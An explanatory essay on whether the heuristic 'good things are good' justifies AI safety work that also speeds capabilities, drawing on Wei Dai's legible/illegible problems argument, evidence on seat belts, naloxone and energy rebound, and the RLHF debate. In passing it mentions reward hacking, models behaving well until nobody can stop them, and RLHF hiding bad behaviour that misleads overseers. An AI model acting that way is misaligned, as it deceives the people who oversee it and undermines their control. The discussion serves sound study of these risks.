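# "Good things are good": does the heuristic justify AI work that also speeds up capabilities?

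## What "good things are good" claims and where the phrase comes from

"Good things are good" is a rule of thumb about improvements that other people might respond to badly. Suppose a change plainly helps, but someone argues that nobody should make it because it will make people careless or free them to do something worse. People who invoke the rule would make the change anyway. Read literally, the phrase is a tautology, but they use it to mean that an improvement should be judged without counting how everyone else will react.

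In AI, people say "good things are good" to defend work that brings benefits now but also brings dangerous systems nearer. Suppose a team finds a way to stop a chatbot from inventing medical facts. Fewer patients get bad advice, which is the *direct effect* of the work, meaning the benefit or harm it does by itself, before anyone reacts to it. But a more reliable chatbot also sells better, and the sales attract investors, whose money lets the company build a stronger model sooner. Those are *second-order effects*, which come from how others respond to the work or build on it.

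Whether the earlier model is a bad thing depends on the difference between capabilities and alignment. An AI system's *capabilities* are what it can do, whether or not it does what people want. *Alignment* means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. Many researchers fear that capabilities will advance faster than alignment. On this view, the first systems to match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) or to far surpass them (superintelligence) could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. For these researchers, the *timeline*, the time left until AI reaches a stated level of capability, is also the time left to prepare. Work done for some other purpose can shorten it. Researchers use the term *capabilities externality* for the amount by which such work speeds up dangerous AI capabilities, a harm that falls on others.

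### Wei Dai's argument about visible and hidden problems

In November 2025, an exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, tied the phrase to AI capabilities. It began with Wei Dai's post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which was about why some safety research might do harm, not about the heuristic. Dai is a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years.

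A *legible safety problem*, in Dai's sense, is one that company leaders and policymakers can recognise. An illegible one is a problem they overlook, because it is obscure, or hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. From there the argument takes four steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to allow its deployment, while they can see an open safety problem with it.
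2. A researcher who solves that problem removes an obstacle, so deployment comes sooner.
3. The problems that leaders overlook were never holding deployment back, and they are still there.
4. Sooner deployment leaves less time to solve them.

Dai concluded that, for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), much like work on capabilities. He acknowledged that legibility is a matter of degree and that he treated it as a yes-or-no question for simplicity. He also assumed that other factors, including tractability, were equal, which critics later questioned.

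If he is right, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders then have a reason to wait. In a follow-up comment, Dai pointed out that direct work on a hidden problem can turn harmful once somebody makes the problem visible, if other hidden ones remain. He thought research groups should change direction at that point, but that momentum would keep them working on the same problem.

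Dai came up with the idea while trying to understand why he felt "inexplicably bad" that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to work on alignment. He was puzzled because he had repeatedly said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He decided that he had really wanted more people working on the problems nobody sees.

Many readers asked for examples. Dai's examples of legible problems were "wokeness" for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and, for most other companies, a model that states a wish to wipe out humanity or helps terrorists build bioweapons. Illegible problems are hard to illustrate because most people won't see any given example as a problem. But a few days later he published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. It includes the concentration of power that might follow once advanced AI makes coordination much easier,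 and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. It also includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, which could be a criticism of the heuristic itself.

### The reply, and Dai's answer to it

One commenter said that Dai's post was close to their own thinking, but they were more worried that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. Their main example was RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Dai's own worry, that progress on visible problems gives leaders false confidence and so uses up time, seemed less pressing to them. Dai asked why one shouldn't worry about both.

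The commenter answered that Dai's argument fits a suspicious pattern, which is roughly that we shouldn't make a straightforwardly good change to X because people will respond with bad thing Y. The commenter wrote that the standard reply to such arguments is "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated reply would be to solve the part that is actually a problem instead of trying to have less good stuff. The commenter added that fitting the pattern doesn't make an argument wrong, and did not necessarily endorse either reply. The phrase therefore entered this debate as a description of how people usually respond, and nobody in the exchange defended it as a principle.

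One decent reason to distrust this form of argument is that anyone can use it against any project. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this point in remarks collected in *Quotes*, a compilation on how AI safety work can backfire. He suggests that any project, even alignment research that tries to detect and stop AI scheming, may be good or may excite people into trying something that turns out badly. If the argument can be made against every project, making it is weak evidence against this one, and someone still has to show that the bad response is likely and large in this case.

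Dai then asked how his argument differed from the case against capabilities research, which most people on the forum accept. That case also condemns useful work for its dangerous consequences. The commenter replied that the case against capabilities research does not rely "quite so heavily" on people responding badly, because such research directly involves building a dangerous thing, whatever other people decide afterwards.

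Dai gave two answers. First, some capabilities work is indirect, such as a theoretical advance that might be very useful to people who build AI systems but isn't itself a system. Second, even someone who directly builds a more capable AI does no harm until other people do something foolish, such as deploying it before solving its safety problems or failing to secure it. He added that proponents of capabilities research tend to make the same "good things are good" argument. They say everyone eventually wants an AI that is both safe and highly capable, so one should work on capability and either not worry about strategy or trust everyone else to do their share.

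Dai seems to have the better argument, at least in its form. If a claimed harm is suspect whenever it depends on other people's bad decisions, then much of the claimed harm from capabilities research is suspect too, which is the result the commenter was trying to avoid. The remaining difference is one of degree. Another reader under the post noted that a catastrophe could begin while a company is still testing or even training a model, without anyone making a bad decision about deployment. A training run for the largest model yet is much closer to that than a new theorem about learning algorithms is. Even so, the number of human decisions between a piece of work and its harm is a poor measure of risk, because some of those decisions can be predicted with near certainty. For example, if a method halves the cost of training a model, companies will use it.

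His closing remark about trusting everyone else is a separate and arguably more damaging objection. Capabilities researchers have in mind an AI that is both safe and capable, but their own work supplies only the capability. Unlike a repaired roof, which keeps the rain out whatever the neighbours do, a very capable AI is good only if somebody makes it safe in time. Anyone who calls it plainly good is therefore assuming that others will handle safety. That assumption might be fair in a field where safety work keeps pace and somebody has the power to stop a launch, but it needs evidence beyond the claim that good things are good.

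### Whether leaders hold back at all

Most of the objections to Dai's argument were to its first step. One reader called it "the halt assumption" and doubted it. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This failure was very legible, yet about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected that competitive pressure would push leaders to deploy a system even if researchers had shown them, in terms they understood, that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. A third said that with the right incentives, people, including leaders, can be amazingly good at failing to notice obvious problems.

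Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. As one participant in the thread replied, the models that companies were releasing at the time weren't that dangerous, so we can infer little from the companies' casual attitude about how they would handle a system they believed could kill people. The Pentagon contract shows that an embarrassing failure does not stop a sale, but a frightening failure still might.

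Dai answered by narrowing the claim from "legible safety problems" to safety problems that are likely to hold up deployment, and said the conclusion still follows. The logic holds, but the argument now applies to considerably fewer problems. If leaders would launch with a problem unsolved, solving it makes the system safer without bringing the launch forward. A critic of a particular piece of safety research therefore has to show that the problem it addresses would have delayed a launch at the company in question.

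The Carlsmith case illustrates how hard that can be. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or anyone else would slow down because of a subpar model spec, the document that sets out how a company's models should behave. On this view, if Carlsmith stayed away, the spec would be worse and dangerously capable AI would arrive just as fast. That is a claim about the *counterfactual effect* of the work, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had done it. If the claim is right, Dai's discomfort at the news was misplaced.

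Work on a visible problem can instead encourage caution. A reader of Dai's post brought up research on jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get a model to ignore its restrictions. When researchers keep finding that attacks succeed and defences fail, their results give policymakers a reason to be more cautious. Dai's second step is about researchers who succeed, but much safety research consists of showing that something doesn't work.

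### Whether the visible problems have to come first

Dai had anticipated a different objection in a footnote restating a view held by Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 to concentrate on theory. In Dai's restatement, solving a less legible problem sometimes requires solving more legible ones first. Scalable alignment, which means keeping AI systems aligned as their work becomes too hard for their supervisors to check, may depend on first learning to align current models. If so, there is a case for working on the more legible problems even if one accepts everything Dai says about lost time.

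In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano makes this point and another that Dai's restatement leaves out. He finds it hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions, and he thinks most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. He also says that most audiences are unmoved by research on a speculative problem if nobody has yet tried the obvious fix or seen the problem occur, especially when they can already see plenty of more mundane failures.

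If mundane failures crowd out deeper ones, fixing the mundane ones may expose the deeper ones, and making hidden problems legible is what Dai most wants. A commenter on his post argued that the best time to work on a catastrophic risk is probably once it has become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in real systems and test their fixes. Dai had compared problems while holding tractability fixed, and the commenter replied that tractability and legibility rise together. The commenter conceded that a legible problem also attracts more people, so each extra researcher adds less.

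In a footnote, Dai responds to Christiano that he would dispute the details of the dependency and how promising the existing approaches to scalable alignment are. He would also ask whether there are problems even less legible than scalable alignment that would be safer and more valuable to work on. That question is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the dependency in cases where it holds. People who know the history of RLHF well still disagree about whether the dependency held there.

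### A presumption or a rule

So far "good things are good" has covered two quite different pieces of advice.

The modest claim, *the heuristic as a presumption*, is that speculative second-order harms should get less weight than direct benefits unless there is strong evidence for the harms. Jeff Kaufman defends something close to this in *Commonsense Good, Creative Good*. Kaufman thinks people should normally do straightforwardly good things, embrace the standard virtues and not worry about the second-order effects of minor choices, because tracing the consequences of every decision takes a lot of time and risks strange errors. Kaufman reserves careful analysis for the very small fraction of decisions that matter most.

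Two comments under Dai's post give some evidence, though no data, of what happens without such a presumption. One commenter complained that the slogan "advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing you can do" terrifies people out of thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways, and has almost certainly done more to deprive the field of good ideas than to slow capabilities. Another had the opposite impression, that harmful capabilities have advanced more than opportunities have been missed, and added that the question would be difficult to study without bias.

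The stronger advice, *the heuristic as a rule*, is to pursue direct benefits regardless of second-order effects. Scott Alexander's parable *The Security Guard* illustrates the problem. A guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night, and it is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. His new policy is right 99.9% of the time, but he now provides no value, because the shop employs him for the one night when it isn't the wind. Someone who ignores second-order effects on principle could likewise be right about nearly every improvement they make but miss the few where those effects far outweigh the benefit.

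The parable doesn't apply to people whose job isn't to watch for burglars. A nurse or a bridge engineer can follow the rule and do very little harm. But whether to join a company that builds the most capable AI systems, or to publish a method that makes such systems cheaper, looks like the kind of decision that Kaufman reserves for careful analysis. People who quote the heuristic to defend those choices often rely on the plausibility it has in ordinary life.

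### Weighing the benefit against the lost time

Careful analysis needs something to compare. The simplest version is an inequality. Work is worth doing if

B + S > T × C

where B is the direct benefit, S is the safety gain, T is the time by which the work brings danger forward, and C is the cost of losing one unit of that time. The product on the right is the capabilities externality, expressed as a loss.

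Here is the medical chatbot example again, with invented numbers. Eight billion people are alive, and each extra year of preparation lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing a year of preparation therefore means 80 million more deaths in expectation, and losing a day means about 219,000. The chatbot fix saves 50,000 patients. It also teaches researchers something about honesty in AI systems, which lowers the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point and so saves another 80,000 lives in expectation. The benefits on the left side total 130,000 lives, so the fix is worth doing if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than about fourteen hours.

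Suppose someone estimates the acceleration at one day, but on weak evidence. A person who treats the heuristic as a presumption might count only a tenth of that day, or about 22,000 lives lost, and go ahead. Given good evidence for the day, the same person would count all of it and stop. Someone who follows the heuristic as a rule counts none of it and goes ahead either way. The tenth is arbitrary, and a large enough harm would still outweigh the benefit after the discount. If the weak evidence pointed to a month, a tenth of the harm would be about 660,000 lives, five times the benefit.

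The answer also depends on whose lives we count. Counting future generations multiplies S and C by the same enormous factor but leaves B, the benefit to patients, unchanged. B then becomes negligible, and the chatbot team can speed up capabilities by just under nine hours before the harm outweighs the benefit. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, C may be smaller, and could even be negative, because a delay also postpones whatever cures advanced AI might bring.

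T is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, because it is a counterfactual. If a rival would have found the same fix six months later, the team has advanced one technique by six months at most, and the whole timeline by much less, since progress also depends on chips, money and trained people. Some of the lost time may also be regained later, because existing methods and hardware can hold an *overhang*, unused potential that could later cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and work that uses it now leaves less for the jump. A chatbot fix could pass the test comfortably and still be the wrong project for the team if another project offers a larger S for each hour of T. Advocates of *differential development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones rather than changing the speed of everything, would have the team look for such a project.

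## Seat belts, naloxone and efficient cars: how often responses cancel a direct benefit

Anyone who treats "good things are good" as a presumption assumes that people's responses seldom undo a direct benefit. Nobody can test that assumption on AI systems that don't exist yet, but economists have tested it on other improvements, three of which have decades of data.

### Hirschman's complaint about perversity

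The argument that a reform will backfire is much older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Hirschman (1991) sorted the standard objections to civil rights, democracy and the welfare state into three kinds. The perversity thesis is that an attempt to improve something will make it worse. The futility thesis is that the attempt will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will do too much harm by endangering something valuable that people have already won.

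Hirschman distrusted these objections because opponents raised them against nearly every reform. An essayist in The New York Review of Books sums up his verdict on them as "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". The LessWrong commenter had the same suspicion about Wei Dai's argument.

Hirschman's critics had a fair reply. The blogger Haspel (2006), in *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility*, called the scheme less a taxonomy than a nosology, a classification of diseases. The scheme's weakness is that an argument can fit it and still be right. If a welfare programme really did trap people in poverty, a critic who said so would be correct, but would also be using the perversity thesis. The political scientist Hochschild (2018) gave a mixed verdict in the title *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential but Also Wrong*.

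Hirschman didn't think that reforms are safe either. Near the end of the book Hirschman advises people to assess the dangers of both action and inaction, and adds that the worst is not always sure to happen. So we need to know how often it does happen, and for that it helps to have a number. Call it the offset:

offset = (benefit expected if nobody reacts − benefit observed) ÷ benefit expected if nobody reacts

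An offset of 0% means that responses cancelled none of the direct benefit. At 100% the futility thesis is true, and above 100% the perversity thesis is true. The offset doesn't measure jeopardy, which is harm to something other than what the reform was meant to improve.

### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that the economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975 and found that deaths had not fallen. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) gives the finding he was most confident of as "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

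Peltzman's explanation was *risk compensation*, which means that people who feel safer take more risks. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the effect on the people inside. That would be an offset of 100%. The abstract of Peltzman's own monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), makes a milder claim, that the evidence fits "some increase in driver risk-taking".

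The stronger claim did not hold up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations, found them unstable and objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Peltzman published a reply. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) later re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

The best-known later test is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They followed all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when every state except New Hampshire began to require belts. Belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so they reasoned that more of these people should die if belts make drivers careless.

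Cohen and Einav found that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars. They looked only at changes in belt use that the new laws had produced, since the dates of those laws depended mostly on legislative calendars and had little to do with road deaths. Without this restriction, the data seemed to support Peltzman, because states with more belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars. But people also buckle up more where driving is dangerous, so the danger could have been causing the belt use.

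A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Taken at face value, one set of Cohen and Einav's estimates implies that about 13 more people died outside cars for every 100 lives that belts saved inside them, and the margin of error allows for up to roughly 40. In another version of the same model, deaths outside cars fell slightly. When they related deaths directly to the laws, one version showed roughly 9% more deaths outside cars in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. They could not explain this rise, which disappeared in the other version, but they doubted that careless driving was the cause.

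The government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If belted drivers were taking more risks and dying as a result, that would explain some of the gap. If it explained the whole gap, the offset would be between 46% and 73%. Cohen and Einav instead thought the estimates differed because the government had calculated the effect of belts from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from what observers count at the roadside.

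Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for a seat belt violation cut deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%. In their main estimates, deaths among people outside cars did not change. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed a significant rise in those deaths after states moved from weak to strict enforcement, so there may be some risk compensation. The offset for seat belts is probably small, and in both studies the laws saved lives on balance.

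### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly enough. By mid-2017 every US state had made it easier to get, usually by letting pharmacists supply it to people without their own prescription. Some people worried that users would take more opioids, or stronger ones, if they knew naloxone was available.

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) found support for that worry. They compared cities before and after a naloxone law took effect with cities elsewhere that didn't have one yet. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%. Deaths did not change on average, but in the Midwest they rose by 14%, which would be an offset of more than 100% and therefore a case of perversity.

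Doleac and Mukherjee say the laws could increase emergency visits and thefts through riskier drug use or because people whom naloxone saves go on using drugs. The data can't separate the two, so the increases are hard to interpret. Someone who survives an overdose in March may be back in an emergency room in June, and that second visit counts as a harm in the figures even though it could only happen because the person lived. The finding on deaths has less of this problem, so it matters more.

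Rees and colleagues got a different result on deaths in *With a Little Help from My Friends*. Using yearly state data from 1999 to 2014, they found that access laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee replied that their own monthly, local data and fuller controls for other drug policies were more precise. Some evidence supports them. In *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, researchers linked a group of state policies that included naloxone access laws to more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine. These researchers suspected that users were switching to illicit drugs, which seems a likelier response to limits on prescriptions than to an antidote.

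The published version of the moral hazard paper, Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), is more cautious. Its title no longer includes "moral hazard". In the abstract, Doleac and Mukherjee report no net measurable reduction in deaths, do not mention the Midwest, and say that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

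*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers a reason why the laws might have seemed useless. Until February 2016, most naloxone came as an injection, which took training to give. Then Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use, went on sale. Before the spray, laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly added about 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents each quarter. After it, the same states saw an increase of about 9.2.

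Deaths followed a similar pattern. Peet and colleagues looked at overdoses that didn't involve fentanyl, an opioid so strong that one dose of naloxone is often too little. Before the spray was available, the laws had no significant average effect on these deaths. Afterwards, these deaths fell in both groups of states. The drop was only marginally significant in states that already had laws, and considerably larger in states that passed them later. Deaths involving fentanyl did not fall in either group.

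If they are right, much of the apparent offset wasn't real, because the early laws put little naloxone in the hands of people who could use it and so produced little direct benefit for riskier drug use to cancel. But Rees and colleagues found fewer deaths in data that end before the spray existed, and the 30% rise in theft is harder to explain if the laws did so little.

Researchers have also asked drug users directly. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, followed 189 people in Melbourne who were trained to use naloxone and given a supply. After adjustment for other changes in their lives, they injected about 9% less often than before, but the margin of error runs from 31% less to 20% more, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They did not use drugs alone more often either.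 Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also cite a review of five earlier studies, none of which found that people used heroin more after getting naloxone. One possible reason is that naloxone can bring on withdrawal, so people may not want to rely on being revived with it.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of naloxone's benefit is offset by changes in drug users' behavior, because nobody knows how many lives the naloxone laws would have saved without those changes. Estimates of the laws' net effect on deaths range from a fall of about a tenth to no change, though one study found a rise in one region. Net harm is possible in some places, but the evidence for it is weak.

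Other protections have provoked bigger responses. Doleac and Mukherjee cite Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, who found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. They also cite Cohen, of the seat-belt research, and Dehejia, who found that car insurance causes a large increase in traffic deaths. The insurance case is one of jeopardy, because insurance still protects drivers from financial loss, as intended, but does harm elsewhere.

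### Energy efficiency

A car that uses less fuel per mile is cheaper to drive, so its owner may drive more. Economists call this the *rebound effect* and measure it the same way as the offset. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner runs it more and uses one of those kilowatt-hours, the rebound is 10%. A rebound above 100%, which economists call backfire, would mean that efficiency increases energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this could happen with industrial energy.

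Direct rebound, which happens when people use an efficient product more, is fairly easy to estimate from responses to price changes. If a 10% fall in the cost of driving makes people drive 2% more, about 20% of the fuel saving is lost. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the more reliable studies for rich countries and found that most implied a direct rebound of 5% to 25%.

The rest of the rebound is harder to measure. People spend the money they save on other things, which also take energy to make. Lower demand for oil lowers its price, so buyers elsewhere use more of it. This price effect can be large, but it can't cause backfire by itself, because the price only stays lower if total demand has fallen. Efficiency might also speed up economic growth or lead to new inventions that use energy, but there is very little evidence on either.

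Gillingham and colleagues guess that the total rebound effect would not exceed 60% in most cases, with 30% coming from consumers, 25% from lower energy prices and 5% from growth. They found no convincing evidence of backfire across a whole economy, although some simulations produce it under certain assumptions.

Newer estimates are, if anything, higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound across the economy may erode around half of the expected savings. Stern (2020) thought there was still no definitive estimate but that some of the evidence pointed to a large effect. Researchers have argued both for and against backfire in recent decades (Stern, 2025, *The rebound effect*).

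Backfire has happened on a smaller scale. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that paid households to replace old appliances with efficient ones. New refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7%, and new air conditioners increased it. The new machines may have been bigger or quieter, and the households also had the subsidy to spend. The air conditioners saved no energy, but their owners presumably had cooler homes, so Gillingham and colleagues count the rebound as a benefit unless the extra energy use severely harms others. If extra use offsets 50% of the energy savings, that doesn't mean half the good of the improvement is lost.

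### How much of this carries over to AI

This evidence supports the presumption reasonably well. Responses often reduced the benefit, by roughly half for energy, but they seldom cancelled it, and the clear reversals were local or disputed. Responses probably offset even less of the benefit of everyday improvements, because economists tend to study cases where they already suspect an offset.

The heuristic does worse when people treat it as a rule. Someone who ignores responses will overrate a project that loses half its benefit to them, and may choose it over one with a slightly smaller direct benefit that loses nothing. They would also have missed what happened with HIV treatment.

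The size of the possible harm is one of several reasons to be careful about applying any of this to AI. A careless driver can kill a few people, so even if drivers had become much more careless after putting on seat belts, the result would have been some thousands of extra deaths a year. The response that people fear in AI could kill everyone, and if it is as rare as the burglar in Scott Alexander's parable, a sample of three improvements would almost certainly not include it.

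The harms in these studies were also easy to count, and people could undo the policies that caused them. About 40,000 Americans a year died on the roads during the period Cohen and Einav studied. Even with that much data, their test of Peltzman's claim came 28 years after he made it. Four states repealed their seat-belt laws and restored them within about two years. Belt use fell sharply after the repeals and recovered as soon as the laws returned. But a laboratory that publishes a cheaper way to train AI models can't withdraw it after seeing how its rivals use it.

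AI also differs from the seat belt case in how many people respond. Millions of drivers each made a small choice about how fast to go, and economists could estimate the average effect of those choices. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. One of them might react to a rival's better product by doubling its spending on the next model, and there would be too few other responses to average that out.

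Risk compensation also involves a different kind of response: individuals feel safer and take more risks, whereas the worry about capabilities externalities is mostly about investment and invention. The closest equivalent in these three bodies of evidence is the effect of energy efficiency on growth and innovation, which Gillingham and colleagues describe as the part of the rebound effect with the least concrete evidence.

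## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that made products better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the subject of the best-documented dispute over an AI safety measure that attracted investment. Safety researchers developed RLHF so that AI systems would do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success started a race between Microsoft and Google to build stronger models.

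### How the method works

Many tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that turns a robot's sensor readings into a score for scrambled eggs. A rough formula will often reward something people didn't want. So they had the system learn the score from people's choices:

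1. A person sees two samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give scores that predict these choices.
3. The system practises, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from the reward model.

The second step uses a formula much like the one that rates chess players. If the reward model gives sample A a score of a and sample B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

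e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

In 2017 the samples were video clips, one or two seconds long, of Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues presented this as a step towards easing the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also found that people had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because otherwise the system could exploit mistakes in the reward model. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

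### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who started the work at OpenAI, never expected simple RLHF to be enough. People can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and a system might behave well only until nobody can stop it. He was more interested in methods that might fix these problems, such as having AI assistants help people judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong later. He built RLHF partly to change their minds.

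Christiano's first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, didn't look promising. A larger OpenAI team finished its first such project in 2019. By the time Christiano left in early 2021, some of his colleagues were working on putting the method into products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to do what its user wanted. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers that the model had written. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

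The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should have used only information from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41%). But they were no less biased, and they produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

The commercially important result was that people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than spending on larger ones. This is good news for anyone who wants companies to invest in alignment, but it also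 means that a safety team had found one of the cheapest ways to improve the product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued, in part, that researchers must solve basic problems before harder ones, a point Wei Dai later took up in a footnote. Christiano added that some more ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He also thought that researchers who had never built such systems were too quick to dismiss complicated plans as unworkable.

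Christiano's defence mostly addressed the criticism that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have built it. In general, he expected safety research to contribute little to total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

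He also thought that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Similarly, he preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the higher cost leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of any delay.

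Christiano then said that trying to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want reminded him of lobbying against improvements to the tax code, so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This analogy relies on "good things are good", which is persuasive about taxes. But he conceded that the tactic might be fine for someone who wants lower taxes, and thought it counterproductive only for someone who wants to reduce the harm that taxes do. Many critics of RLHF are like the person who wants lower taxes, because they want AI to arrive later.

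Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that using it makes it easier to produce realistic examples of AI systems misleading their overseers. Without RLHF, he expected companies to try many other hacks before they looked for a deeper fix.

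He estimated the harm in a footnote that he added much later. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He guessed that this put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten, and said it would be wrong to dismiss the effect as unimportant.

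### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

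Christiano said the model underneath ChatGPT was much more capable than GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit, since OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of the underlying technology also deserved some. If each got credit on Habryka's scale, he said, the total would be 100,000% of the variation in AI investment instead of 100%.

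Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and thought it could easily have been 50% higher or lower. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

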